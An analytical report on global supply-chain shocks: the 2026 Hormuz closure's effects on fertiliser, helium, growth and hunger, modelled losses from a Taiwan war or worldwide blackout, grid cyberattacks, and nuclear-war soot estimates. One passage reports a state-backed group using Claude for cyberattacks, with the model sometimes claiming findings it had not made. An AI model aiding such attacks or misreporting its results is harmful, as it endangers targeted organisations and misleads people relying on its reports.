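IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) found that by September nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but phosphate was still scarce and expensive because producers could not get enough sulphur.

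The likely explanation is how nitrogen fertiliser and sulphur are made. Any country with gas and a factory can make nitrogen fertiliser, so high prices encourage producers outside the Gulf to make more. Sulphur is almost entirely a by-product of oil and gas processing, and a refinery won't process more crude just because sulphur is expensive. When Gulf oil and gas output fell, sulphur output fell with it, and no other region could quickly replace it. Mining companies compete for what remains, because they use sulphuric acid to extract copper and nickel from ore.

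Governments can make such shortages worse. Arita, Wang and Glauber warn in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* that decisions by exporters outside the Gulf could have a large effect on a market already under strain. China had restricted its fertiliser exports before the war. Subsidies can have a similar effect by keeping demand high. India protects its farmers from high world prices, so they have little reason to buy less, and countries that can't afford subsidies have to cut back more.

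The phosphate shortage threatens harvests less than a similar nitrogen shortage would. Crops need nitrogen every season, but phosphate builds up in soil, and a farmer who has used plenty of it for years can often skip a season without losing much yield. This helps little in much of sub-Saharan Africa, where many soils have never had enough phosphate.

Helium looked like a bigger threat to industry. Qatar separates it from natural gas and produced about a third of the world's supply before the war. Hospitals use it to cool MRI scanners, and chipmakers use it in their factories. It is hard to stockpile because liquid helium slowly boils away, and a shipping container of it lasts only a month or two.

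A helium shortage bad enough to stop chipmaking would have shown up quickly in South Korea, which makes most of the world's memory chips and bought much of its helium from Qatar. Yet in October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026 because of strong foreign demand for its chips, according to Hou (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This suggests that the big chipmakers found enough helium, though the evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out higher costs or shortages for smaller buyers.

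### Why the world economy kept growing

In October the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025. Not all of the slowdown is due to the war, because in January the IMF had already forecast growth of 3.3%. World growth fell much further after the first oil shock, from more than 6% in 1973 to less than 1% in 1975.

Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that, without the buffers, the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points. Rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere, the use of stocks and the economy's lower dependence on oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. These figures are modelled, but the lower dependence on oil is well documented. The world now uses less than half as much oil per dollar of output as it did in 1973.

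Investment in AI also helped, because companies' heavy spending on data centres and chips creates work for builders and exports for the countries that make the equipment. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports the IMF's view that this investment has offset the energy shock. AI's clearest measurable effect on this crisis has therefore been to soften it, at least in the world average. However, Gulf Industry reports that in September the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, listed AI's growing demand for energy among the pressures on the market.

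Growth differs widely between countries. In October, 32 economies accounted for 95% of the world's growth, compared with 54 in April. AI investment can't replace missing diesel shipments, and it does little for countries that make no chips and have few data centres. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). If investors lose confidence in AI while the strait is still closed, growth will lose one of its main supports.

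### Who was hurt

The worst economic losses are in the Gulf. The IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than a tenth in 2026. It expects the economy of Saudi Arabia, which has the pipeline to the Red Sea, to shrink by 3.3%. Hilotin reports in *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* that thousands of seafarers were still stranded in late August.

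Most of these countries have large savings, but poor importers do not. The IMF says many poor importers face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes at once. Oil will probably average about $96 a barrel in 2026, roughly $28 more than in 2025. A country that imports 100,000 barrels a day, slightly less than Kenya uses, would pay about $1 billion more over the year. If its currency also fell against the dollar, the increase would be larger in local currency.

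Physical shortages were worst in Asia, which normally buys most of the oil and gas that passes through the strait. Cooking gas was among the fuels affected. Before the war, India imported more than half of its cooking gas, mostly from the Gulf. When cooking gas runs short, families cook with wood or dung, and the smoke damages their lungs.

Nobody yet knows how many more people have gone hungry. UN agencies usually publish their main estimate of undernourishment in the middle of the following year, so the 2026 estimate should come out in mid-2027. Before the war began, the World Food Programme expected 318 million people to face acute hunger in 2026. With a total that large, even an increase of several million would be hard to attribute to the closure, just as it was hard in 2022 to separate the effect of the invasion of Ukraine from that of drought.

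None of this amounts to collapse, because most people can still get food, fuel and medicine, and those who can't usually can't afford them. The world has lost a great deal of oil over many months without a collapse, which counts against the idea that losing one chokepoint, even the most important one for energy, would be enough to bring down the world's supply chains.

### How long the buffers can last

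Markets adapted in 2026, but several of the adaptations can't be repeated. At the rate the IEA's members were releasing oil in May, 400 million barrels would last 160 days. There were 8.2 billion barrels in storage before the war, but companies need a large part of that to keep pipelines and refineries running. In October the IMF warned that stocks were falling towards levels that could cause sharp price jumps. The surplus that cushioned the first months is also gone. In August the IEA expected a deficit of 1.8 million barrels a day for July to September.

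Some of the new routes are also exposed to attack. Saudi Arabia's detour depends on Yanbu, and tankers from there to Asia normally pass Yemen, where the war has spread, according to the Irish Examiner. In October the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen and is allied with Iran, claimed a strike that set fire to a Saudi oil facility south of Riyadh, as a photograph in Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) shows. Losing Yanbu would remove another 5 million barrels a day, about as much as each of the 1970s oil shocks did.

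Forecasters have already been too optimistic about when the closure will end. The IMF's July forecast assumed that the war would wind down that month. Its October forecast assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will be broadly normal by October 2027. Iran's almost daily attacks in December make this look doubtful. The IEA expects recovery to become harder the longer the crisis lasts, according to Euronews' *Middle East conflict poses biggest threat to global energy security in history* (2026).

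The delay matters most for food. Many farmers in the Northern Hemisphere had bought their spring fertiliser before the strait closed, so the 2026 harvests are a weak test of how the closure affects food supply. Farmers who planted later had to pay the higher prices or use less, and those planting in 2027 face the same choice.

During the last surge in fertiliser prices, nitrogen use fell by 3.4% worldwide in 2022 but by 7.9% in the least developed countries, according to UN data in Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming*. The world cereal harvest still reached a record in 2023, partly because farmers who use a lot of fertiliser can cut back slightly and lose little of their crop. Farmers who use very little lose more for each kilogram they give up, and they are mostly in poor countries. Hunger could therefore worsen this time in the places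 that cut back most, even if the world harvest is good.

Bad weather could make this worse. Forecasters have warned of a strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, South-East Asia and Australia and can weaken the Indian monsoon. Farmers in southern Africa plant most of their maize between October and December and start harvesting it around April, so they could be harvesting the first crop hurt by both drought and expensive fertiliser more than a year after the strait closed.

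## Supply failures worse than any yet seen: a war over Taiwan and a worldwide loss of power

When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, oil importers had large stocks and other places to buy. Researchers have studied two supply failures in which stocks and alternative suppliers would be much scarcer. In one, China blockades or invades Taiwan and the world loses its main source of advanced computer chips. In the other, electricity fails across the world for more than a year and most industry stops. Neither has happened, so the best available evidence comes from models.

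### Why chips are harder to replace than oil

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process data, according to a Bloomberg Economics report reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026). The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* puts the share at 92%, but that figure dates from 2019. One company, TSMC, makes most of these chips to other firms' designs.

Advanced chips are harder to replace than crude oil. A refinery that loses its usual crude can buy a similar grade elsewhere, but a chip design fits one manufacturer's process. Moving it to another company's factory means reworking and retesting it, which usually takes more than a year. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel make anything comparable to TSMC's best chips. A new factory takes several years to build and can cost more than $20 billion. Even the first AI chips from TSMC's new factory in Arizona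 had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC's packaging technology is particularly important for advanced AI processors, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Chip stocks are also smaller than oil stocks. Before the war with Iran, the world had enough oil in storage to cover about 79 days of demand, whereas Bloomberg expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade. Governments would struggle to build a chip reserve like the one they keep for oil, because it would have to include thousands of different designs, many of which would soon be out of date.

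A shortage of cheap chips can cause as much trouble as a shortage of expensive ones. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) points out that basic chips normally sell for a few cents, yet a shortage during the pandemic stalled production of many goods. In a standard economic model, buyers pay more for the scarce chip and a car becomes very slightly more expensive. But in the short run there may be no chips to buy at any price, and carmakers can't ship cars without them.

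### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg modelled several scenarios for Taiwan. The table shows how much smaller each economy would be after one year under the three worst.

| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | – |

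A war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year. Its effect on world output would be about 30 times that of the Hormuz closure, which the IMF estimates at 0.3 percentage points after allowing for the buffers.

These results depend heavily on what Bloomberg assumed about chips. In the blockade, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%, in line with the loss of chips. In the war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the cuts outside China grow to 75% and 65%. That may be too pessimistic for cars, because the same report estimates that Taiwan supplies only about 18% of the chips carmakers need, and that other countries can replace many of the older types that electric cars use. On the other hand, if every industry that uses chips had to stop completely, the world would lose more than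 15% of its output.

Chips directly account for less than half of the loss. The industries that use them make up 5.3% of the world economy, so even a 75% fall in their output would reduce world output by about 4%. The rest must come from losses among their suppliers, lost trade and falling financial markets. Bloomberg assumed that trade between the United States and China would stop, that US allies would put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and that fighting would disrupt ports across East Asia. Its estimate is higher because it calculated losses for a full year, although it thought a war of a few months plausible, and lower because it left out shortages of critical minerals.

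By June, Bloomberg's estimate of the world's loss had fallen to "more than 8 percent", according to Leonard (2026) in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*. Germany would lose about 14% and China roughly half that, down from Bloomberg's February estimate of 11% for China. Such a large change in four months is a reason not to rely on the decimal places. Stimson cites a lower estimate from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a year-long blockade would cost the industries that depend on Taiwan's chips about $1.6 trillion. Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade is nearly $6 trillion, but it covers the whole economy.

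Another model gives a very different answer. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) calculates that closing the main shipping routes around Taiwan, Malacca and Korea all at once would reduce world output by only about 0.4%, since most ships could take a longer route. The model doesn't include a loss of Taiwan's chips, because they leave by air. If both models are roughly right, losing the shipping lanes would do much less damage than losing the chip factories.

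The Hormuz closure is a partial check on this kind of model. Veetil and Vemmarath estimate that it cuts world output by 2.8%, or by at least half that once they allow for the pipelines that bypass the strait. The IMF's estimate is 0.9 points even without the buffers. South Korea loses production worth about 10% of its GDP in Veetil and Vemmarath's model, whereas the IMF expects its economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026. Veetil and Vemmarath say their figures are not forecasts, because they ignore oil reserves and the substitutes people find when prices are high. Bloomberg's estimates for Taiwan may be too high for similar reasons, but probably by less, because chips are much harder to replace than oil.

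AI has increased the financial risk. In 2024 Bloomberg estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, and at that time TSMC's 20 biggest customers had a combined market value of $7.4 trillion. By early 2026 the ten biggest alone were worth $14 trillion. AI investment helped the world economy through the Hormuz closure, but it could not do the same in a war over Taiwan, because new data centres need TSMC's chips.

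Raymond Greene, the head of the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said in September that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War (Focus Taiwan, *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's*, 2026). That is possible in dollars, because the world economy is far bigger now. But it is hard to believe as a share of output, given that Japan's economy shrank by about half in 1945 alone.

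### Whether this would be a collapse

A contained war would cause extremely severe disruption but probably not a collapse. World output fell by an estimated 15% between 1929 and 1932, more than in Bloomberg's war scenario, yet most people could still get essentials.

Losing the supply of chips would also do damage more slowly than losing oil, which is used up when it is burned. A tractor or water pump that already has its chips would keep working, so the damage would build up over years as machines broke down and nobody could replace the parts. Some medical goods would run short much sooner. Leonard mentions pacemakers and insulin pumps, whose production Taiwan dominates. Many insulin pump users could go back to injections, but patients who need a pacemaker have no such alternative.

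Sharing out the remaining chips could be as difficult as making them. At one closed exercise, European officials were confident that their economies could cope if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. Delegates representing Taiwan and the United States then told them that the US would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on US military support.

The loss of other trade is a greater risk to essential goods. India, which makes cheap medicines for much of the world, gets around 70% of its imported drug ingredients from China. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and keeps only about two weeks' supply of gas, so a complete blockade could cause a collapse there, affecting 23 million people. Japan and South Korea also rely on ships for most of their fuel and much of their food. A worldwide collapse would probably require either fighting that closed ports in several countries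 for many months or the use of nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's scenario excludes nuclear weapons and attacks on the US or Chinese mainland.

### What drones and AI planning might change

US commanders expect drones to be central to defending Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. Ukraine's experience is only a partial guide, because the strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, beyond the range of most of the small drones used at the front there. Both sides would need larger drones or would have to launch small ones from ships.

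Drones could reduce the damage to supply chains or make it worse. If they sank enough landing ships, they could end an invasion quickly or persuade China not to try one. But they could also prolong the war, which Bloomberg expected to last only a few months, partly because US stocks of weapons are limited. The war with Iran has since used up many of those weapons. If cheap drones replaced the missing missiles, both sides could keep fighting and the factories would stay cut off for longer.

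AI planning software would help staff find and rank ships or missile launchers, as it helped US staff find targets in Iran. But the locations of the chip factories are already known, and China could cut off their exports with an ordinary blockade. Fighting could also shut the factories without hitting them directly, if they lost electricity or their engineers stayed at home. As with Hormuz, AI would therefore matter mainly if it made the war more likely or changed its length.

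AI could make a war over Taiwan more likely by raising the value of the chips made there. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would harm the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, which might tempt the Chinese government to invade if it felt it was losing the AI race. It adds that many analysts think there is at least a 10% chance of an invasion within a decade. Bloomberg judged that war was probably not imminent, and by its figures, China has a strong reason to avoid one.

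### Farming without industry

A worldwide loss of electricity would be much worse, because almost everything that supplies people with essentials uses it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect of such a loss on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat.

They began with maps of actual harvests around 2010, which divide the world into cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator. For each crop they fitted an equation of this form:

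ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the cell, such as how much nitrogen its fields receive, how much of the land farmers irrigate, or its climate. Each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with higher yields. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the yield, removing an input cuts the harvest by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers fitted the equation to 80% of the cells and checked it against the other 20%. They then recalculated the yields with reduced inputs.

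In the first year, farmers use what is left in storage. Electric irrigation pumps stop at once, and leftover fertiliser covers about 12% of normal nitrogen use. Tractors keep running, because the world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage and farms use around 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. From the second year there is no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticide. Farmers work the land with cattle, one for every five hectares, and the only nitrogen they add comes from the cattle's manure.

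| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields drop sharply once the machines stop. Losses are largest where farming is most intensive. Yields fall by almost half in North America and by up to 75% in parts of central Europe, but by only about a quarter in Africa, where many farmers already use few of these inputs. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* found a similar pattern.

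No modern harvest has failed on this scale. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) examined crop records from 1961 to 2023 and found only one year in which world production fell by more than 5%.

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger than their estimate. Their model leaves out seeds, which matter most for maize, because farmers buy hybrid seed that would be hard to produce without industry. It also leaves out how quickly farmers could learn to plough with animals. An earlier study, which took its figures from existing literature, estimated the eventual loss at 60%. The rice estimate looks especially optimistic, since the model implies that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

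A deeper weakness is that the method compares places that use a lot of fertiliser with places that use little, and these differ in many other ways. Farmers who have never had fertiliser grow crops that suit poor soil, while a farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost it would have the wrong seed and no oxen. Phosphate already in the soil would help for a few years, but the model doesn't include it.

Food supplies could fall by less than the 48% drop in the harvest. Much of the world's maize and soybean crop feeds animals, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people would slaughter most livestock and eat the crops themselves. The world also has four to seven months of food in storage, but it would have to be transported. In their model, nearly all the diesel goes to farms and petrol is left for essential transport, although most freight lorries and trains can't run on petrol. Cities would lose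 running water when the pumps stopped, long before a poor harvest. This scenario clearly meets the definition of a supply-chain collapse, but it is uncertain how many people would survive it and whether anything could cause it.

### Food trade after a catastrophe

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined these yield losses with 2022 data on which countries sold grain and soybeans to each other. It found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports, and that many would lose 70% to 100% if a nuclear winter struck at the same time.

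In the model, a country that loses 30% of its harvest cuts its exports by 30%. I would be surprised if governments kept exporting that much. A country that normally exports 20% of its grain eats the other 80%. If it loses 30% of its harvest, it has only 70% left, which is less than its own people normally eat, and its government would probably ban exports altogether.

In the model, the rice trade holds up fairly well because India, the largest exporter, uses relatively little fertiliser and keeps selling. But in July 2023 India banned exports of ordinary white rice over much smaller worries about prices and the monsoon. *International crop trade networks* (2019) found that the rice trade is especially prone to chains of such bans, in which one country's ban frightens others into imposing their own. The loss of a few large exporters could then do more harm than the fall in yields. When Jehn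 and colleagues removed the most active exporters one by one, the wheat network broke down once 10% to 20% were gone.

Some places could feed themselves. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, which is close to the median size for a city worldwide. Its gardens and parks could feed a fifth of the population, and about 11 square kilometres of nearby farmland could feed the rest. Another square kilometre of rapeseed would provide enough fuel for the tractors. This is encouraging for small cities with good land around them, but less so for cities like Cairo and Mumbai, where few people live in separate houses with gardens, as most Palmerston North residents do.

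### What cyberattacks have done so far

*It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI among the possible causes of a massive food shock, alongside war, volcanoes and pandemics. Moersdorf and colleagues name four things that could cut off power worldwide: a solar storm, an extremely deadly pandemic, a series of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and a coordinated cyberattack on many grids. The first two would have nothing to do with AI-driven war. High-altitude nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics across a continent, and AI would contribute to them mainly by making nuclear war more likely. AI might carry out or assist a cyberattack directly.

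Cyberattacks on power grids have so far done less harm than their reputation suggests. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within one to six hours. A year later another attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply for roughly an hour. Security researchers later concluded that the attackers had probably meant to damage equipment too, but that part of the attack failed. In October 2022 hackers caused another outage during a wave of missile strikes, and the missiles did far more lasting damage.

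NotPetya was a much more expensive attack, although it didn't target a grid. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released destructive software in Ukraine that spread to companies around the world within hours. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's containers, had to rebuild its computer network, and ports from New Jersey to Mumbai came to a standstill. One undamaged copy of some vital data survived on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. The drug company Merck had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile because it couldn't make enough.

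NotPetya showed that a single attack can disrupt essential supplies in many countries at once, including the attacker's own, where it hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. But the attack destroyed data, not ships or cranes, and Maersk had most of its network running again in about ten days.

### What AI has changed

By late 2026 AI models could do much of the work of hacking. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, but it sometimes claimed to have found things it hadn't, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

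AI can also find serious flaws in software that much of the world uses. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

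Five days without a mass attack is weak evidence that the danger had passed. Still, researchers who wanted to fix the flaws found them first, and the same fix worked everywhere. A website's owner can also usually install an update in minutes, whereas a grid operator may have to wait months for a safe time to shut equipment down.

### Whether the power could stay off

The best argument for taking a worldwide loss of power seriously is that the need for skilled labour has limited attacks on grids until now. The hackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 spent months inside the power companies' networks before the attack, and every company's system is different. If AI could do that work cheaply, an attacker could prepare to strike hundreds of companies at once. Some preparation has already happened without much AI. In 2024 US agencies said that Chinese hackers had been inside some American infrastructure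 networks for at least five years, apparently to be ready for a conflict. A war over Taiwan could therefore cause blackouts as well as a loss of chips.

A blackout lasts for years only if equipment breaks and nobody can replace it. Almost all of Italy lost power in September 2003 after a tree caused a fault on a Swiss power line, but operators restored power to every region in about 19 hours, according to *Insights and decision support for home health care services*. Large transformers are the most worrying parts because manufacturers often build them to order and take 12 to 24 months to make them. A cyberattack can sometimes cause physical damage. In a 2007 test, US government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands. If an attack destroyed transformers in many countries at once, the factories that make replacements might also have no electricity.

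Disabling the world's grids would be much harder than damaging one generator. Grids contain protective equipment that disconnects machines before they burn out, and some of it doesn't depend on software that an attacker can reach. Different countries use different equipment, so one attack is unlikely to work on all of them. Defenders can use AI too. Ukraine's experience also gives reason to doubt a quick collapse, because its engineers have kept much of the grid working despite Russian attacks by hackers and by thousands of missiles and drones.

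Governments also have a reason not to shut down every grid, because they would lose their own suppliers and customers, and perhaps their own electricity. But attackers can lose control of what they release, as happened with NotPetya. This is the main reason to worry about the autonomous cyber-weapons that Dubber and Lazar discuss, which could keep spreading without orders. Even if such software spread everywhere, it would still have to break heavy machinery in many different systems, and no known attack has come close to that.

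A blackout of several days across one large region seems plausible in a war between major powers, with or without AI. A failure that lasts more than a year across most of the world is still conjecture, and the crop losses that Moersdorf and colleagues modelled apply only to such a failure. A long failure confined to North America would fall between these two cases. It would damage the harvest of one of the world's biggest food exporters, but other countries could still send fuel, fertiliser and transformers.

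Utilities can make the worst case less likely. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protecting grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion worldwide, excluding protection against cyberattacks. Utilities can also maintain the ability to run a grid by hand, which is how operators restored power in Ukraine in 2015. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) warn in *No Place to Hide* that operators of more modern grids are less likely to have that option.

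## Nuclear war: how much smoke would reach the stratosphere

A nuclear war might put far more soot into the stratosphere than any past war, because each bomb could set a district alight at once. Most of the smoke would come from the burning city rather than the explosion. Toon, Turco and colleagues calculated in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007) that the fires at Hiroshima released more than a thousand times as much heat as the bomb that started them.

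The usual test case is a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs over the other's cities. Each bomb has a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. Estimates of the soot that would reach the stratosphere range from almost none to 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) or more. All of these estimates come from models, and they differ mainly because researchers disagree about a few inputs.

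### The calculation step by step

The amount of soot is a product of six numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel burned × share of the soot that escapes rain and reaches the stratosphere

Toon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would start a fire that burned 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. They modelled strikes on the most crowded districts but did not claim that a real war would follow that pattern.

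Few cities have a survey of their burnable material, so Toon and colleagues estimated it from population. Around 1980 the developed world had about 11.4 billion tonnes of burnable material, mostly wood, and 1.1 billion people, or roughly 11 tonnes per person.

Their average is about 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Wood produces 10 grams, petroleum products 60, plastics 80 and asphalt roofing 100. Although wood makes up 83% of the fuel, the other materials produce more than half of the soot.

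They also assumed that rain removes a fifth of the soot as it rises. The heat of the fires carries the rest to the upper troposphere, and sunlight then lifts it into the stratosphere. The climate scientist Alan Robock led a companion study that simulated this second stage.

| Input | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 100 | 100 fires |
| Area of each fire | 13 km² | 1,300 km² |
| People per km² | 22,000 | 28.6 million people |
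| Fuel per person | 11 tonnes | 315 million tonnes of fuel |
| Share that burns | 100% | 315 million tonnes of fuel |
| Soot per kg of fuel | 20 g | 6.3 Tg of soot |
| Share that escapes rain | 80% | 5.0 Tg of soot |

This table gives the population density needed to reach 5 Tg, the amount that many climate studies use for this war. That density is plausible. The parts of Hamburg that burned in 1943 had about 20,000 people per square kilometre, and the deaths that Toon and colleagues calculated for the ten most crowded targets in India and Pakistan imply about 50,000. The other 90 targets would be less crowded.

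### How the answer shrinks

Toon and colleagues themselves doubted that city-dwellers in poorer countries have as much fuel around them as those in rich countries. They had little direct evidence, so they looked at measures that might vary with the amount of fuel. Large cities in developing countries produced about half as much rubbish per person as those in rich countries and had 38% as many vehicles, but Indian offices had about as much to burn on each floor as British ones. They settled on about half as much fuel per person, which reduces the total in the table to 2.5 Tg unless the average target is twice as crowded.

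The soot figure may also be too high. The National Academies cite a review that recommends 7.68 grams per kilogram for burning buildings, well under half of Toon's average. But a city also contains fuel tanks and vehicles. Researchers measured 39 and 53 grams per kilogram in smoke from oil burning at sea after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, much closer to Toon's 60 grams for petroleum than any measurement from Kuwait. The right average for a city therefore depends heavily on how much oil and plastic it contains.

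Another doubtful assumption is that everything burns. An explosion knocks buildings down before the fire spreads, and concrete rubble can bury the wood and furniture. The next table shows how the 5 Tg estimate changes when some inputs change and the others stay the same.

| Change | Soot reaching the stratosphere |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 Tg |
| Half as much fuel per person | 2.5 Tg |
| Half of the fuel burns | 2.5 Tg |
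| 7.68 g of soot per kg of fuel | 1.9 Tg |
| Half as much fuel per person and 7.68 g of soot per kg | 1.0 Tg |
| All three changes | 0.5 Tg |

Although none of these changes is extreme, together they remove nine-tenths of the soot. The modelling study *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict* addressed this uncertainty by simulating the same war several times, with soot emissions from 1 to 12 Tg.

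The inputs to these estimates can also go up. Toon and colleagues noted that plastics use per person in the United States had doubled between 1980 and 1995, and that doubling the plastics in their calculation would raise the soot by about 13%. Larger bombs would also burn larger areas. In 2019 Toon, Robock and others estimated that a war in which India and Pakistan use 250 weapons of up to 100 kilotons would produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot.

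The factors in this product are also connected. The amount of fuel affects both how much soot a fire makes and how hot it burns, and therefore how high the soot rises. A district with half the fuel could put much less than half as much soot into the stratosphere.

This mainly affects whether the fires merge into a firestorm. Researchers think, based on fires in the Second World War, that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings burning at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The National Academies know of no climate study that has applied these conditions. Most climate studies assume that every bomb starts a firestorm, which the National Academies consider unlikely.

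The Nagasaki fire supports their view. The bomb was more powerful than Hiroshima's, but the fire burned only about a quarter as much area, probably because of hills, firebreaks and a shortage of fuel. If half of the 100 fires in the first table were that small, the total would fall from 5 Tg to about 3.1 Tg.

### The dispute between Rutgers, Colorado and the weapons laboratories

The main challenge to the estimates by Robock (Rutgers University) and Toon (University of Colorado) came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) considered the same 100-bomb war but simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming them. They lacked a detailed fuel map of an Indian or Pakistani city, so they used a suburb of Atlanta. They concluded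 that such a war was highly unlikely to cool the world significantly.

The two groups' soot totals are fairly close only because Reisner and colleagues assumed, as a deliberate worst case, that all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot. On that assumption, the Los Alamos fires produced 3.69 Tg in the case without rubble, compared with 6.3 Tg in the first table before any rain. They must therefore have burned only about 4 to 8 million tonnes of fuel, compared with 315 million in the calculation based on Toon's inputs. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, the Los Alamos fires would have produced less than 0.2 Tg.

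The groups therefore disagree about fuel by a factor of at least 40, and the Los Alamos assumption about soot obscures most of the difference. The assumption also strengthens the Los Alamos result, given its fuel estimate, because even an impossibly large amount of soot from those fires had little effect on the climate. The National Academies calculate that with soot measurements from real fires, the effect would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

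Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that a suburb was the wrong place to simulate because its houses are too far apart to feed a firestorm. The bombs in their scenario fall on crowded city centres. Fuel figures support them on this point. American residential areas, including gardens and streets, average about 13 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a third of what a firestorm seems to need.

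The Los Alamos team replied that South Asian city centres contain many concrete buildings, which don't burn readily and which the blast would easily knock down. They also reran their model with about 730 kilograms of fuel per square metre, three times the average implied by the first table. A firestorm formed, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. Using 6% instead of the 80% in the table would give about 0.4 Tg of soot in the stratosphere.

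However, that 6% is probably too low. Only about a tenth of the fuel burned during the simulation, because air could reach only the outer part of the fire. At Hiroshima the bomb exploded at about 8:15, and the firestorm lasted from 11:00 until 15:00. A short simulation misses most of a fire like that, and it ends before sunlight can lift smoke that stopped just below the stratosphere. No simulation yet follows a dense city centre from the blast to the end of the fire with realistic rubble and soot.

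A third group, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found in 2020 that both answers could be right for different fires. They simulated individual smoke plumes and put the results into a climate model. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate hardly changed. When they burned 160 kilograms, as in a large wartime firestorm, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, so sympathy with the university researchers can't explain this result.

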